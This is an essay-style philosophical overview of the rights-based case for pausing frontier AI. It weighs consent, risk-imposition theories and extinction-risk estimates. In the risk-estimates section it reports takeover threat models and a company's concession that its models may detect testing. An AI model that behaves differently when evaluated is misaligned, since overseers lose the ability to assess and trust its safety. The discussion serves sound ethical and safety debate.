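# The rights-based case for pausing AI: imposing a risk of extinction without consent

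## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Supporters of the rights-based case for pausing AI hold that the companies building the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, must not expose everyone alive to a risk of extinction without permission from those people or from someone entitled to decide for them. In their view, great expected benefits, such as cures for diseases, do not replace that permission. Philosophers have long discussed the underlying moral questions in relation to pollution, medicine and dangerous driving. These questions became more pressing for AI in 2026, as more people inside the leading companies said openly that their own work might kill everyone.

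### A taxi at an opening bridge

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, illustrates the argument with a taxi ride in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). You are riding with your two closest family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump it. You decline, of course, because jumping would save only five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

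Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release a new model, GPT-5. This decision also involves weighing a benefit against a chance of killing everyone concerned, but Häggström sees three differences. First, the taxi passengers know the probability of disaster, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Second, the stakes are vastly larger, since GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. Third, the driver asks the passengers, but Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives are at risk.

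Häggström thinks all three differences make the duty of restraint stronger for Altman than for the driver, but only the lack of permission clearly does. An unknown probability could turn out lower than 1% as well as higher, so Häggström has to put the burden of proof on developers, who should show that the risk is small before they release anything. It is even harder to show that the larger stakes strengthen the duty. Häggström compares the benefits of one product with the loss of everything, and the loss outweighs the benefits. The ratio of benefit to loss changes if we count everything advanced AI might do, including for people who will otherwise die of diseases it could cure.

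Humanity has survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and several successors, but that does not settle whether releasing GPT-5 was permissible. That depends on the risk imposition, meaning an act that raises the chance of harm to other people, whether or not the harm occurs. Häggström's historical example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had looked into whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but in their report on the problem, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The people who ordered the test did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

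### The argument in five steps

Häggström's paper contains most of the pieces of the argument. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death wrongs them, unless those who impose the risk can justify it to them or have authorization for it.
2. Frontier AI development exposes everyone alive to such a risk.
3. The expected benefits do not justify the risk to each person.
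4. Nobody has authorized it.
5. So developers must stop until that changes.

Authorization here means permission from the people at risk, given one by one or through a procedure entitled to decide for them.

Premise 1 is a moral claim that no experiment could confirm. Premise 2 is factual except for the word "serious", which needs a threshold. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of a fatal crash, since crossing any street is far more dangerous. Premise 3 combines factual questions about how large the benefits are and who receives them with the moral question of whether they justify the risk to a person who would receive little. Premise 4 becomes a factual claim once people agree on what would count as permission, and it is probably the least disputed of the four.

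To conclude that developers must stop, the argument needs to show both that they wrong people and that nothing outweighs the wrong. Some philosophers think that moral rules against such wrongs can be broken when enough is at stake. A developer may also object that stopping protects nobody if a rival builds the same system a few months later.

### Constraints, expected outcomes and pauses

Premise 1 describes a constraint, which is a moral rule against treating people in a certain way even when doing so would produce better results overall. Constraints are common in ordinary life. For example, you may not take a colleague's car without asking, even if your errand matters more than hers.

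A consequentialist standard, by contrast, ranks options only by how good their expected outcomes are. A town council with money to rebuild one road junction applies this standard if it picks the junction where the work will prevent the most injuries, regardless of who would have been injured.

The taxi example does not separate the two standards, because a 1% risk to four lives for the sake of five minutes also fails a cost-benefit test. Suppose instead that the taxi is carrying a donor heart, and the patient waiting for it will die if the taxi is late. A 1% risk to four people is 0.04 expected deaths, against one death that is otherwise certain, so the driver should jump if only expected deaths count. Under the constraint, the driver still needs the passengers' permission. Some readers will side with the driver here, and they would have to give up that judgment to accept premise 1. Defenders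 of advanced AI claim benefits that are more like the donor heart than the five minutes.

Much of the writing on extinction relies on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but the rights-based argument doesn't need them. Häggström sympathizes with the focus on future people but now considers it "an impractical detour", because people alive today are in danger themselves.

The argument recommends a conditional pause, which is a halt to building more capable frontier AI until stated conditions on safety and authorization are met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pause of this kind. It starts from a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The signatories want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all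 cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". The paper's draft treaty to put such a ban into practice could last for decades.

One can want a pause without accepting the rights-based argument for it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, thinks AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms now because their security is too weak to keep thieves out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's guess that fixing that security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Christiano's reasons concern national security and losing the ability to slow down later, and don't depend on whether anyone has consented.

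### How large the risk is

No AI has ever taken over the world, so every figure for premise 2 is somebody's judgement. Some of the most recent figures come from Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he called the danger over the coming year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his three-year figure assumes the companies take no proactive steps.

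Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems "call the shots" on Earth, and that you or the US president would have as little hope of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. This is not the same as extinction, though *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as finding it "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover or shortly after. His 10% chance of takeover is therefore not a 10% chance of death for each of us. Premise 1 is about each person's chance of death, and Christiano did not play that down. He told his audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident", as Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026).

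Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

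Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10% to 25%, but it is less clear which outcome the range refers to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, takes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Scher and colleagues quote looser wording from Amodei, "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include disasters that most people survive.

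Outside the companies, Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance, but the survey is three years old and the systems have changed a great deal since.

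The extremes are far apart. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he finds such models more uneven and limited than the companies' announcements suggest.

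Critics cited by Axios say that Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Those motives may explain some of what executives say, but they don't explain well why Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, gave much the same warning when he resigned in September 2026 and left the industry.

Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Two other passages are more useful. Anthropic concedes that its models may notice when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to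 humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). This supports Häggström's point that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. The company also says that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan notes, whereas a builder who endangers the neighbours' houses can insure against the damage.

Informed people disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that the moral argument has to be conditional. We have to ask what developers may do if the chance is around 10%, if it is 1%, and if it is one in a million. Someone who thinks the chance is practically zero can accept every moral claim in the argument and still see no reason to pause.

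### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a leading textbook on AI, made the best-known version of the charge. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told AFP that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". (One bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17%, close to the middle of Amodei's range.) Russell mainly blames governments. According to AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he believes that the heads of the main AI companies each want to disarm but cannot do it alone, because their investors would fire them.

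Coxon, who had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone, which is close to premise 4.

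Officials and lawyers have also taken up the language of rights. Reuters reported in *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) that Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal version of the argument, based on the right to life in international law. Whether a deprivation of life is arbitrary depends partly on whether it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and according to this argument, no aim of research or national defence could be worth human extinction. That is hard to deny, but it assumes the extinction has already happened. Developers act while extinction is only a possibility, and whether the right to life also forbids creating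 that possibility is a further question.

Critics reject the argument at different points. Newport denies premise 2 but still condemns the companies for continuing with something they themselves believe could kill billions. This is a different complaint from saying that they put people at risk. A man who pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly thinks is loaded has shown something terrible about himself, but he has not put anyone in danger of being shot. Newport does want the companies to stop developing long-running agents that use hacking tools and work unsupervised, because he argues that these can do great harm without being superintelligent.

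Other opponents accept that the risk is real and think it worth running. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on extinction risk for decades, denies premise 3 by comparing the development of advanced AI to surgery on a patient who will die without it. A more drastic view rejects the constraint itself. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, ascribes this view to many AI developers, who supposedly lean towards utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximise total wellbeing, and might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. This portrait is hostile, and one can think that expected benefits can justify a risk without holding such an exotic view.

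People inside the companies usually defend their work by saying that if they do not build the technology, somebody less careful will. Häggström accepts that this partly explains what developers do, alongside commercial pressure and confidence in their own ability to handle the problem, but does not accept it as an excuse.

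## Whether exposing someone to risk violates a right

If developers build superintelligence and nothing goes wrong, premise 1 implies that they will still have wronged everyone alive today. It is hard to see how, because nobody will have lost anything.

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Thomson imagines playing Russian roulette on a man called Smith. There is no bullet under the firing pin when she pulls the trigger, and Smith never finds out. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, but philosophers disagree about why, and not all of their explanations apply to AI.

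### A wrong without an injury

One explanation would be that a risk of harm is itself a harm. People would often rather be bruised for certain than face a small chance of death, so the chance seems worse for them than the bruise, and a bruise is a harm. Thomson rejects this argument. People do have this preference, but it doesn't turn the risk into an injury, and Smith is in exactly the state he was in before.

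Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, also doubts that risk is a harm, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* (2007), because of what probabilities are. When a doctor gives a patient a 10% chance of a stroke, she usually means that about one in ten patients like him will have one. That is a fact about the group, and it is not clear how it could make him worse off if he never has a stroke. The figures for AI have even less basis, since we have no group of civilizations that built superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. If Perry is right, the risk itself does not harm people who survive it, and the case for a pause must rest on some other wrong.

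John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, thinks that people at risk do lose something, namely safe options. He starts from Joseph Raz's idea that people can run their own lives only if they have enough options. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. A walker who never hears of the traps and never steps in one has the same experiences as before, but fewer paths are open to her. Oberdiek uses the probabilities that a reasonable person would estimate from the evidence, so he does not need to know how often the harm occurs.

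The Jotwell reviewer finds the comparison between risks and traps inadequate. A trap closes a path because anyone who takes it gets hurt, whereas a risk that never results in harm leaves the path as passable as before. Rowe (2022), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, also denies that risks in Oberdiek's evidence-based sense harm anyone.

Whatever its general merits, Oberdiek's account fits extinction unusually well. Someone who hears about traps in a wood can walk elsewhere, but nobody can escape an AI that kills everyone. If a 10% chance of being killed makes an option unsafe, developers leave people with no safe options. A critic could answer that a danger attached equally to every option doesn't make anyone change plans, so a woman who wanted to become a nurse still can. This answer seems too generous to the developers, since people need to stay alive to carry out most of their plans.

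Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), locates the harm in the fear that a risk causes. A man might envy a neighbour who slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000. He would feel differently if somebody told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised him the same $2,000 if it happened. Even if the attacker pays everyone he injures, he pays nothing to the people who spent the month afraid but were never attacked. Nozick concludes that the public has an interest in forbidding such acts, not only in making attackers pay. Many people are now afraid of AI, and nobody compensates them for it. But fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Smith felt none.

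Thomson thinks she would wrong Smith without violating any right of his, because she would have imposed a high risk on him and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. Her view supports the AI argument in that exposing people to a risk can be wrong even if nobody is harmed. But she adds that there may be good reason to impose a risk, even a high one. A developer could offer cures for cancer and dementia as such a reason, and her account does not rule this out in advance.

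By contrast, McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends what Thomson had called the Risk Thesis, that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. He argues that this right explains much of what we already believe. You may use force to stop someone from playing Russian roulette on you, without waiting to find out where the bullet is, but not to stop someone from being rude. A government may punish people for imposing certain risks. Permitting force and punishment is how we treat violations of rights.

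On McCarthy's view, it doesn't matter whether the harm actually occurs, because he judges an act by its expected consequences rather than its actual ones. Killing someone deliberately is then the special case in which the probability of death is one. Premise 1 needs this account, but the account seems to count far too many acts as rights violations.

### A right that would keep everyone in bed

If people have a right against every risk of death, driving past a pedestrian violates her right, since the car might hit her. Flying over her house or meeting her for coffee while coming down with a cold violates it too. If it is always wrong to violate a right, nobody may drive, fly or meet anyone. Holm (2016) calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*.

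Philosophers have used very small risks to test whether exposing someone to risk violates a right. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) gives the example of making toast, which exposes someone to a chance, perhaps one in billions, of dying in a fire. Thomson imagines a landowner who throws a log onto the highway. A man in Hong Kong that day could have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over it. Thomson is reluctant to say that the landowner violated the rights of everyone in the universe who could have got there.

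In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder finds it plausible that people who have a right not to be harmed also have a right not to be put at risk, but notes that in a technological society our actions constantly endanger others. The same problem arises when giving moral rules to a machine. According to D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, an AI forbidden to do anything with a nonzero probability of serious harm cannot do anything at all.

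One could reply that the right covers only risks above a certain size. Nozick saw a problem with this for defenders of natural rights, who have traditionally held that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. They cannot say that small harms don't count, yet a sufficiently small chance of death is, in expectation, no worse than losing a pin. Nozick could not think of a principled place for them to draw the line. It remains a question whether anyone has since found a principled way to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before imposing the risk violates a right.

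D'Alessandro also discusses a different argument for paralysis, by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Almost anything you do slightly changes when other people conceive children, and therefore which people will exist. You then help to cause all the harms in those people's lives. If causing harm is much worse than failing to benefit people or allowing harm, you should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro prefers a reply by Charlotte Unruh, who denies that causing harm is worse than allowing it when the act raises nobody's prior risk of being harmed. Her reply may exempt most everyday acts from the argument, but it doesn't exempt driving or developing AI, which do raise other people's risk.

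### The driver who objects to AI

The blogger Nicholas Decker uses the paralysis problem against opponents of AI in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026). He wants developers to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what humans can, even at a substantial risk of extinction. He thinks that people who believe in moral constraints could not easily oppose this "without hypocrisy", because their own everyday acts endanger others. They might run somebody over while driving to work, give someone the flu by talking to them, or, while playing outside, catch a disease that goes on to wipe out humanity. Decker concludes that endangering others does not by itself make an act wrong, and that anyone who then argues about the size of the danger has already "acceded to consequentialism".

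Decker is right that saying an act might kill everyone is not enough. His disease example shows that an afternoon in the park also has some absurdly small probability of killing everyone. But McCarthy's version of the right shows why Decker's last step doesn't follow.

McCarthy repairs the view by giving up the idea that rights are absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I will die without a little of a drug that you have plenty of. I may take what I need, although the drug is yours, and I owe you compensation afterwards. McCarthy, who borrows much of this from Thomson, concludes that one may infringe a right when the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it, with heavier burdens requiring more good.

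McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A one in ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a one-unit harm that is certain. Professional risk analysts often use the word "risk" for this product, as Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) notes. A small risk needs only a small good to justify it. McCarthy imagines going for a drive in the country every Sunday, which exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one in a million chance of death each time. The pleasure of the drive is enough to make it permissible. Speeding normally isn't permissible, though it may be if someone in the car is critically injured and needs a hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good could justify the largest risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation.

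McCarthy uses numbers throughout his argument, but he is not a consequentialist. A consequentialist would accept any risk whose expected benefits even slightly exceed its expected harms. McCarthy requires the good to be greater than the burden, and probably much greater, and he allows that some burdens are too heavy for any good to outweigh. He uses numbers to determine which acts the constraint forbids, much as a driver can follow a speed limit without calculating which speed would have the best outcome.

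The risks from driving and from AI also differ greatly in size. Someone who drives past Jones every Sunday for fifty years imposes a total risk on him of about 0.26%. If AI development carries a 10% chance of extinction, it exposes Jones and everyone else on Earth to nearly forty times that risk. A person can therefore drive and consistently condemn AI development. Even if she were a hypocrite, her objection could still be correct, just as a man who speeds can be right that other people should not drive drunk.

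The case would be different if the chance of extinction were one in a million, like the risk of a single drive. But an example from McCarthy suggests that the number of people exposed also matters. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour faces a one in a hundred thousand risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each face a one in a million risk. McCarthy thinks that if using the pond is wrong, so is using the river, although each person downstream bears only a tenth of the neighbour's risk. This suggests that people's rights add up to a stronger constraint. McCarthy admits that philosophers understand very little about how rights add up, but if rights do add up, eight billion people can have a serious complaint about a risk that would be trivial for one.

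McCarthy's repair could still help Decker somewhat. In the case of the taxi with the donor heart, saving the patient's life is a hundred times greater a good than a 1% risk of death is a burden on any one passenger, so McCarthy's theory might well allow the jump. The driver ought to ask the passengers first, since they are right behind him, but McCarthy says only that one ought to seek consent in such cases, not that one must obtain it. His right against risk is therefore weaker than the constraint in premise 1. Anyone who adopts it has to consider how advanced AI might benefit people, and cannot object only that nobody consented. Exposing everyone to a 10% risk of death probably belongs with the radiation at the top of the scale, but McCarthy leaves the exact boundary to intuition, and his account does not settle the question for much lower risks.

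### Compensation when nobody is left

When it is permissible to infringe someone's right, there is usually a duty to compensate them. Driving, for example, seems acceptable partly because injured pedestrians can claim on the driver's insurance.

McCarthy compares two rules for compensating people exposed to risk. Under what he calls the Direct Payment Rule, anyone who imposes a risk pays everyone exposed to it, whether or not they are harmed. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, whoever imposes the risk pays only those who are harmed, but pays them in full. McCarthy argues that guaranteeing full payment for harm already compensates everyone exposed, since people who escape harm have lost nothing and people who are harmed are repaid. The Natural Lottery Rule is also far cheaper to administer, and it doesn't require anyone to know how large the risk was. That would be very convenient for AI, because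 nobody knows how large its risk is.

A guarantee of compensation is worth nothing if everyone dies, because nobody is left to pay or be paid. But this doesn't by itself set AI apart from driving, since a pedestrian who is killed can't receive compensation either. If that were enough to forbid an activity, most everyday activities would be forbidden.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes an ingenious way to compensate people for ordinary deaths. The law could require killers to pay their victims' estates, and people could sell the right to that future payment to a company while they are alive, so that they could spend some of the money themselves. Nozick concedes that this doesn't fully compensate the person who dies, but each of us might find it a reasonable arrangement beforehand. It works because deaths on the road happen one at a time, and the estates, companies and courts outlast the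 victims. It would fail for extinction, because no company would buy a claim that falls due only when the company, its customers and the debtor no longer exist.

That leaves direct payment in advance. Suppose everyone would accept a 1% risk of death for $10,000, far less than American regulators assume when they value safety. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, well over half of the world's annual output. Developers might reply that they will instead compensate people with new medicines and cheaper goods. McCarthy's definition allows for this, because a benefit compensates you for a risk if it leaves your prospects, on balance, as good as they would otherwise have been. Whether AI would do that for each person depends on age, health and many other factors, and is part of the question of whether the gamble can be justified to each of us.

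Nozick would also object to payment in kind because someone who takes what he wants and pays just enough to leave the owner no worse off keeps all the gains from the exchange. The fair price is whatever the two would have agreed on, and the best way to find it is to let them negotiate. Nozick allows exceptions when negotiation is impossible or extremely costly, and bargaining individually with eight billion people surely qualifies. But the exceptions don't cover acts that frighten people even when they expect to be compensated, or cases where compensation can't be paid, and extinction risk falls into both categories.

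If everyday risks are permissible only because people have a duty to compensate those they harm, then developers are in the wrong, and lowering the probability of extinction does not by itself change that. They would have to pay in advance or remove the danger. Disasters that leave survivors fit this account more easily, because the survivors could sue. But Anthropic has told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Nozick finds it hard to say whether people violate others' rights by taking risks they could not pay for. He thinks a society that banned every uninsured risk would not be very free, but he also sees no reason why some people should bear the burden of other people's freedom.

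### Trading risks

Nozick describes a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thinks people would agree to a system in which everyone may impose "normal" risks of death on everyone else. Drivers, for example, accept the danger from one another's cars in exchange for being allowed to drive, and they prefer this to a world without cars. Nozick has reservations, mainly about children, who can die in traffic before they have had any comparable benefit from it.

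This kind of reciprocity breaks down with frontier AI. A few companies impose the risk, and a schoolteacher in Lagos cannot expose their executives to anything similar. The companies have a reciprocal arrangement of sorts, since OpenAI and Anthropic endanger each other's staff, but the rest of us are not part of it. It makes no difference that the developers would die too. The taxi driver would also die in a crash, which may show that he is sincere but gives the passengers nothing in return for the danger.

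People can also accept a risk in exchange for a benefit. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He then has to specify the exemptions, and he proposes that others may expose you to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For example, you might live near a chemical plant and never endanger anyone yourself, but you benefit from medicines whose ingredients come from plants near other people's homes.

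A developer could argue that AI fits this scheme. Industrial technology as a whole has killed many people but has also roughly doubled life expectancy, so nearly everyone is better off under a system that permits it. AI would then be one more risk in a system we already accept. But Hansson's condition requires fairness as well as advantage, and executives and investors receive large, certain rewards from AI now, while most people receive a share of the danger and a promise of future benefits. There is also a reason not to use the system's past successes to justify this particular risk. When a chemical plant explodes, the rest of the system keeps running and people learn from the accident, but if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive the later benefits that were supposed to make up for the risk.

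Whether AI works to each person's advantage is harder to settle. Hansson asks whether the person exposed to the risk benefits, so gains for other people cannot make up for her loss. The gamble might be good for a seventy-year-old with heart failure but bad for a healthy child. The exposure probably fails Hansson's test currently because it is unfair, but his account would permit it if developers spread the gains widely and the risk became small enough for everyone to benefit on balance.

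Climate change is a harder case than AI for any right against risk. Richard Endörfer's *Human Rights Against Climate Risks and the Problem of Paralysis* (2025) addresses this case. Nearly everyone emits greenhouse gases, so a strict human right against climate risks would seem to forbid even cooking on a gas stove. The exchange of risks is also unfair, because a farmer on a flood plain may emit very little and lose his land to the emissions of people far away. We can't simply tell everyone to stop emitting, so philosophers have to work out which emissions are excusable.

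The paralysis problem is forceful because a right against all risk would forbid nearly everything people do. A right limited to large, uncompensated and one-sided risks would hardly affect ordinary life. If it forbade training the next frontier model, several thousand engineers would have to work on something else, and everyone would have to make do with the AI that already exists. This may be a serious loss, particularly for the sick, but people could still go about their daily lives.

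### Whether careful developers are excused

Many people would defend their driving by saying that they are careful, since they keep to the speed limit and have their brakes checked. On this view, the right protects us from carelessness, and it is not wrong to impose the danger that remains after reasonable precautions.

Thomson tests how far care excuses people with the case of a man who comes home at nine every evening and switches on the hall light. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, the switch causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door, which luckily misses the neighbour. Most of us don't want to say he acted wrongly. Thomson suspects we hesitate only because we are used to tying wrongdoing to fault, which she thinks is a mistake. But she adds that if he had known about the coincidences and flipped the switch anyway, he would have acted wrongly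 on any view. AI developers cannot plead the same ignorance, because some of them have published their own estimates of the chance that their work ends in catastrophe.

AI developers can say that they take precautions, and some take more than others. Whether these are enough depends on the standard of care. The most careful company passes if the standard is the rest of the industry, even if the whole industry is reckless. If the standard is reducing the danger to a level that most people would tolerate, it is hard to see how any company building superintelligence could pass while Anthropic's own head of alignment science says that the company has no plan for aligning one. Some lawyers would call a precaution reasonable only if its burden is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Applying that test to a pause means weighing expected outcomes again, so the right adds no separate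 constraint. Developers have more reason to like a right to due care than any other repair to the rights-based argument, but it doesn't settle whether they violate anyone's rights.

Nozick's discussion of dangerous factories suggests that taking care does not excuse every risk. He imagines a manufacturer with an efficient but very risky process, which will hurt nobody if all goes well. The neighbours may forbid it, and Nozick sees no reason for them to compensate the owner for lost profits. He contrasts this with a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. Almost everyone drives, and being unable to is a real disadvantage, so the people made safer by the ban should compensate those it stops from driving. The manufacturer loses only his most profitable option and can still earn a living in other ways. Nozick knew that this contrast depends on how one describes an activity, since Russian roulette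 could be described as a more dangerous way of having fun, which everyone is allowed to do. But a company that has to stop training larger models and can still sell its existing ones looks much more like the manufacturer than the driver, and on Nozick's principle the people who stopped it would owe it nothing.

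## How probable a catastrophe must be before the constraint applies

Nozick could not find a principled line between risks that violate a right and risks that do not, and philosophers still disagree about where to draw it. Its position matters for AI because informed estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty.

A constraint against risking everyone's lives could forbid any act that has any chance of ending humanity, or only acts whose chance of doing so exceeds a fixed limit, such as 1%. Alternatively, it could require more justification as the probability and the stakes rise, from a little for a tiny risk to an extraordinary amount for a large one. A fixed limit is an example of a threshold view, on which a constraint applies only once a risk is large enough, or gives way once enough is at stake.

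### A ban at any probability

The philosopher Hans Jonas, who worried about what modern technology could do to the biosphere and to human nature, defended the strictest version of the constraint. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he discusses the element of wager in human action and argues that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action" (English wording as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books).

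In a German passage reproduced in a University of Vienna lecture handout, *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, Jonas allows someone to stake everything other people have under some circumstances to avert the greatest evil, but not to bring about the greatest good, even an earthly paradise. He thinks this rules out the great ventures of technology, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have, not to save what exists or to remedy something intolerable.

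The exception covers only staking other people's interests for their own sake, as a wartime leader might do with a nation. The sentence about humanity as a whole begins with "never" and has no exception. Even if we extended the exception to humanity, a developer would have to argue that AI is needed to prevent something about as bad as extinction. Cures for disease are harder to classify, because they sound like improvement, but someone dying of motor neurone disease could reasonably call her situation intolerable.

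Jonas holds that we should listen more to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. He puts little weight on how likely the disaster is, and according to Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, the mere possibility of the worst case is enough for him.

That brings back the paralysis problem. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

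Jonas's rule is also awkward for advocates of a conditional pause because, read literally, it supports a permanent ban. A conditional pause ends when somebody shows that the risk is low enough, but nobody will ever show that it is zero. Guillaume contrasts Jonas with the precautionary principle used in environmental law, under which measures are provisional and change as scientists learn more. Jonas thought that the uncertainty would never go away.

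Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, rejects the other extreme of banning only acts that are certain to kill everyone, because almost nothing is certain and the ban would practically never apply.

### The trouble with a fixed limit

It seems natural to pick a number in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a rule that permits an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1%. The obvious objection is that 0.1% is arbitrary, since nobody can say why the limit should not be 0.2% or 0.01%. This would perhaps be less troubling if it were the only problem, because speed limits are arbitrary too and we are better off having them.

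A more serious problem appears when several risks are combined. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers on separate paths, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them. Your moral theory allows you to kill a deliberate murderer but never someone innocently unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, and you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 10%. You may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 15%, so it seems you may not shoot both. If you could hit both with one bullet, that shot would be forbidden, although two separate shots would each be allowed.

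Huemer generalizes this into a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two actions is permissible whether or not you do the other, then it should be permissible to do both. Fixed limits violate this principle. They also cause trouble for criminal courts, because a court can be very sure that each defendant is guilty and still be virtually certain to punish an innocent person over thousands of trials.

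Now suppose that an AI company may do anything with less than a 1% chance of killing everyone, and it does ten things with a 0.5% chance each. Every one of them passes. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.995 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 95.1%, so the company has exposed everyone to a risk of about 4.9%. (This assumes that the risks are independent. If they all came from one shared flaw, the total would be lower.)

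One reply, which Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed in 2008, is to apply the limit to each potential victim separately. This works for the skiers, since neither faces more than an 8% risk of being wrongly shot, but it doesn't help with AI, because every release endangers the same eight billion people. Huemer raised the general objection that the problem returns whenever someone endangers the same person repeatedly.

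A better fix is to limit the total risk a company imposes. Hospitals do this with radiation: a technician who has reached her annual dose limit has to stop, even though the next exposure is no more dangerous than the first. A limit on the total also satisfies Huemer's principle, because whether one act is permissible then depends on what else the company does. But somebody has to decide whose acts count toward the total. If ten companies each keep their own total to 1%, together they impose a risk of about 9.6%.

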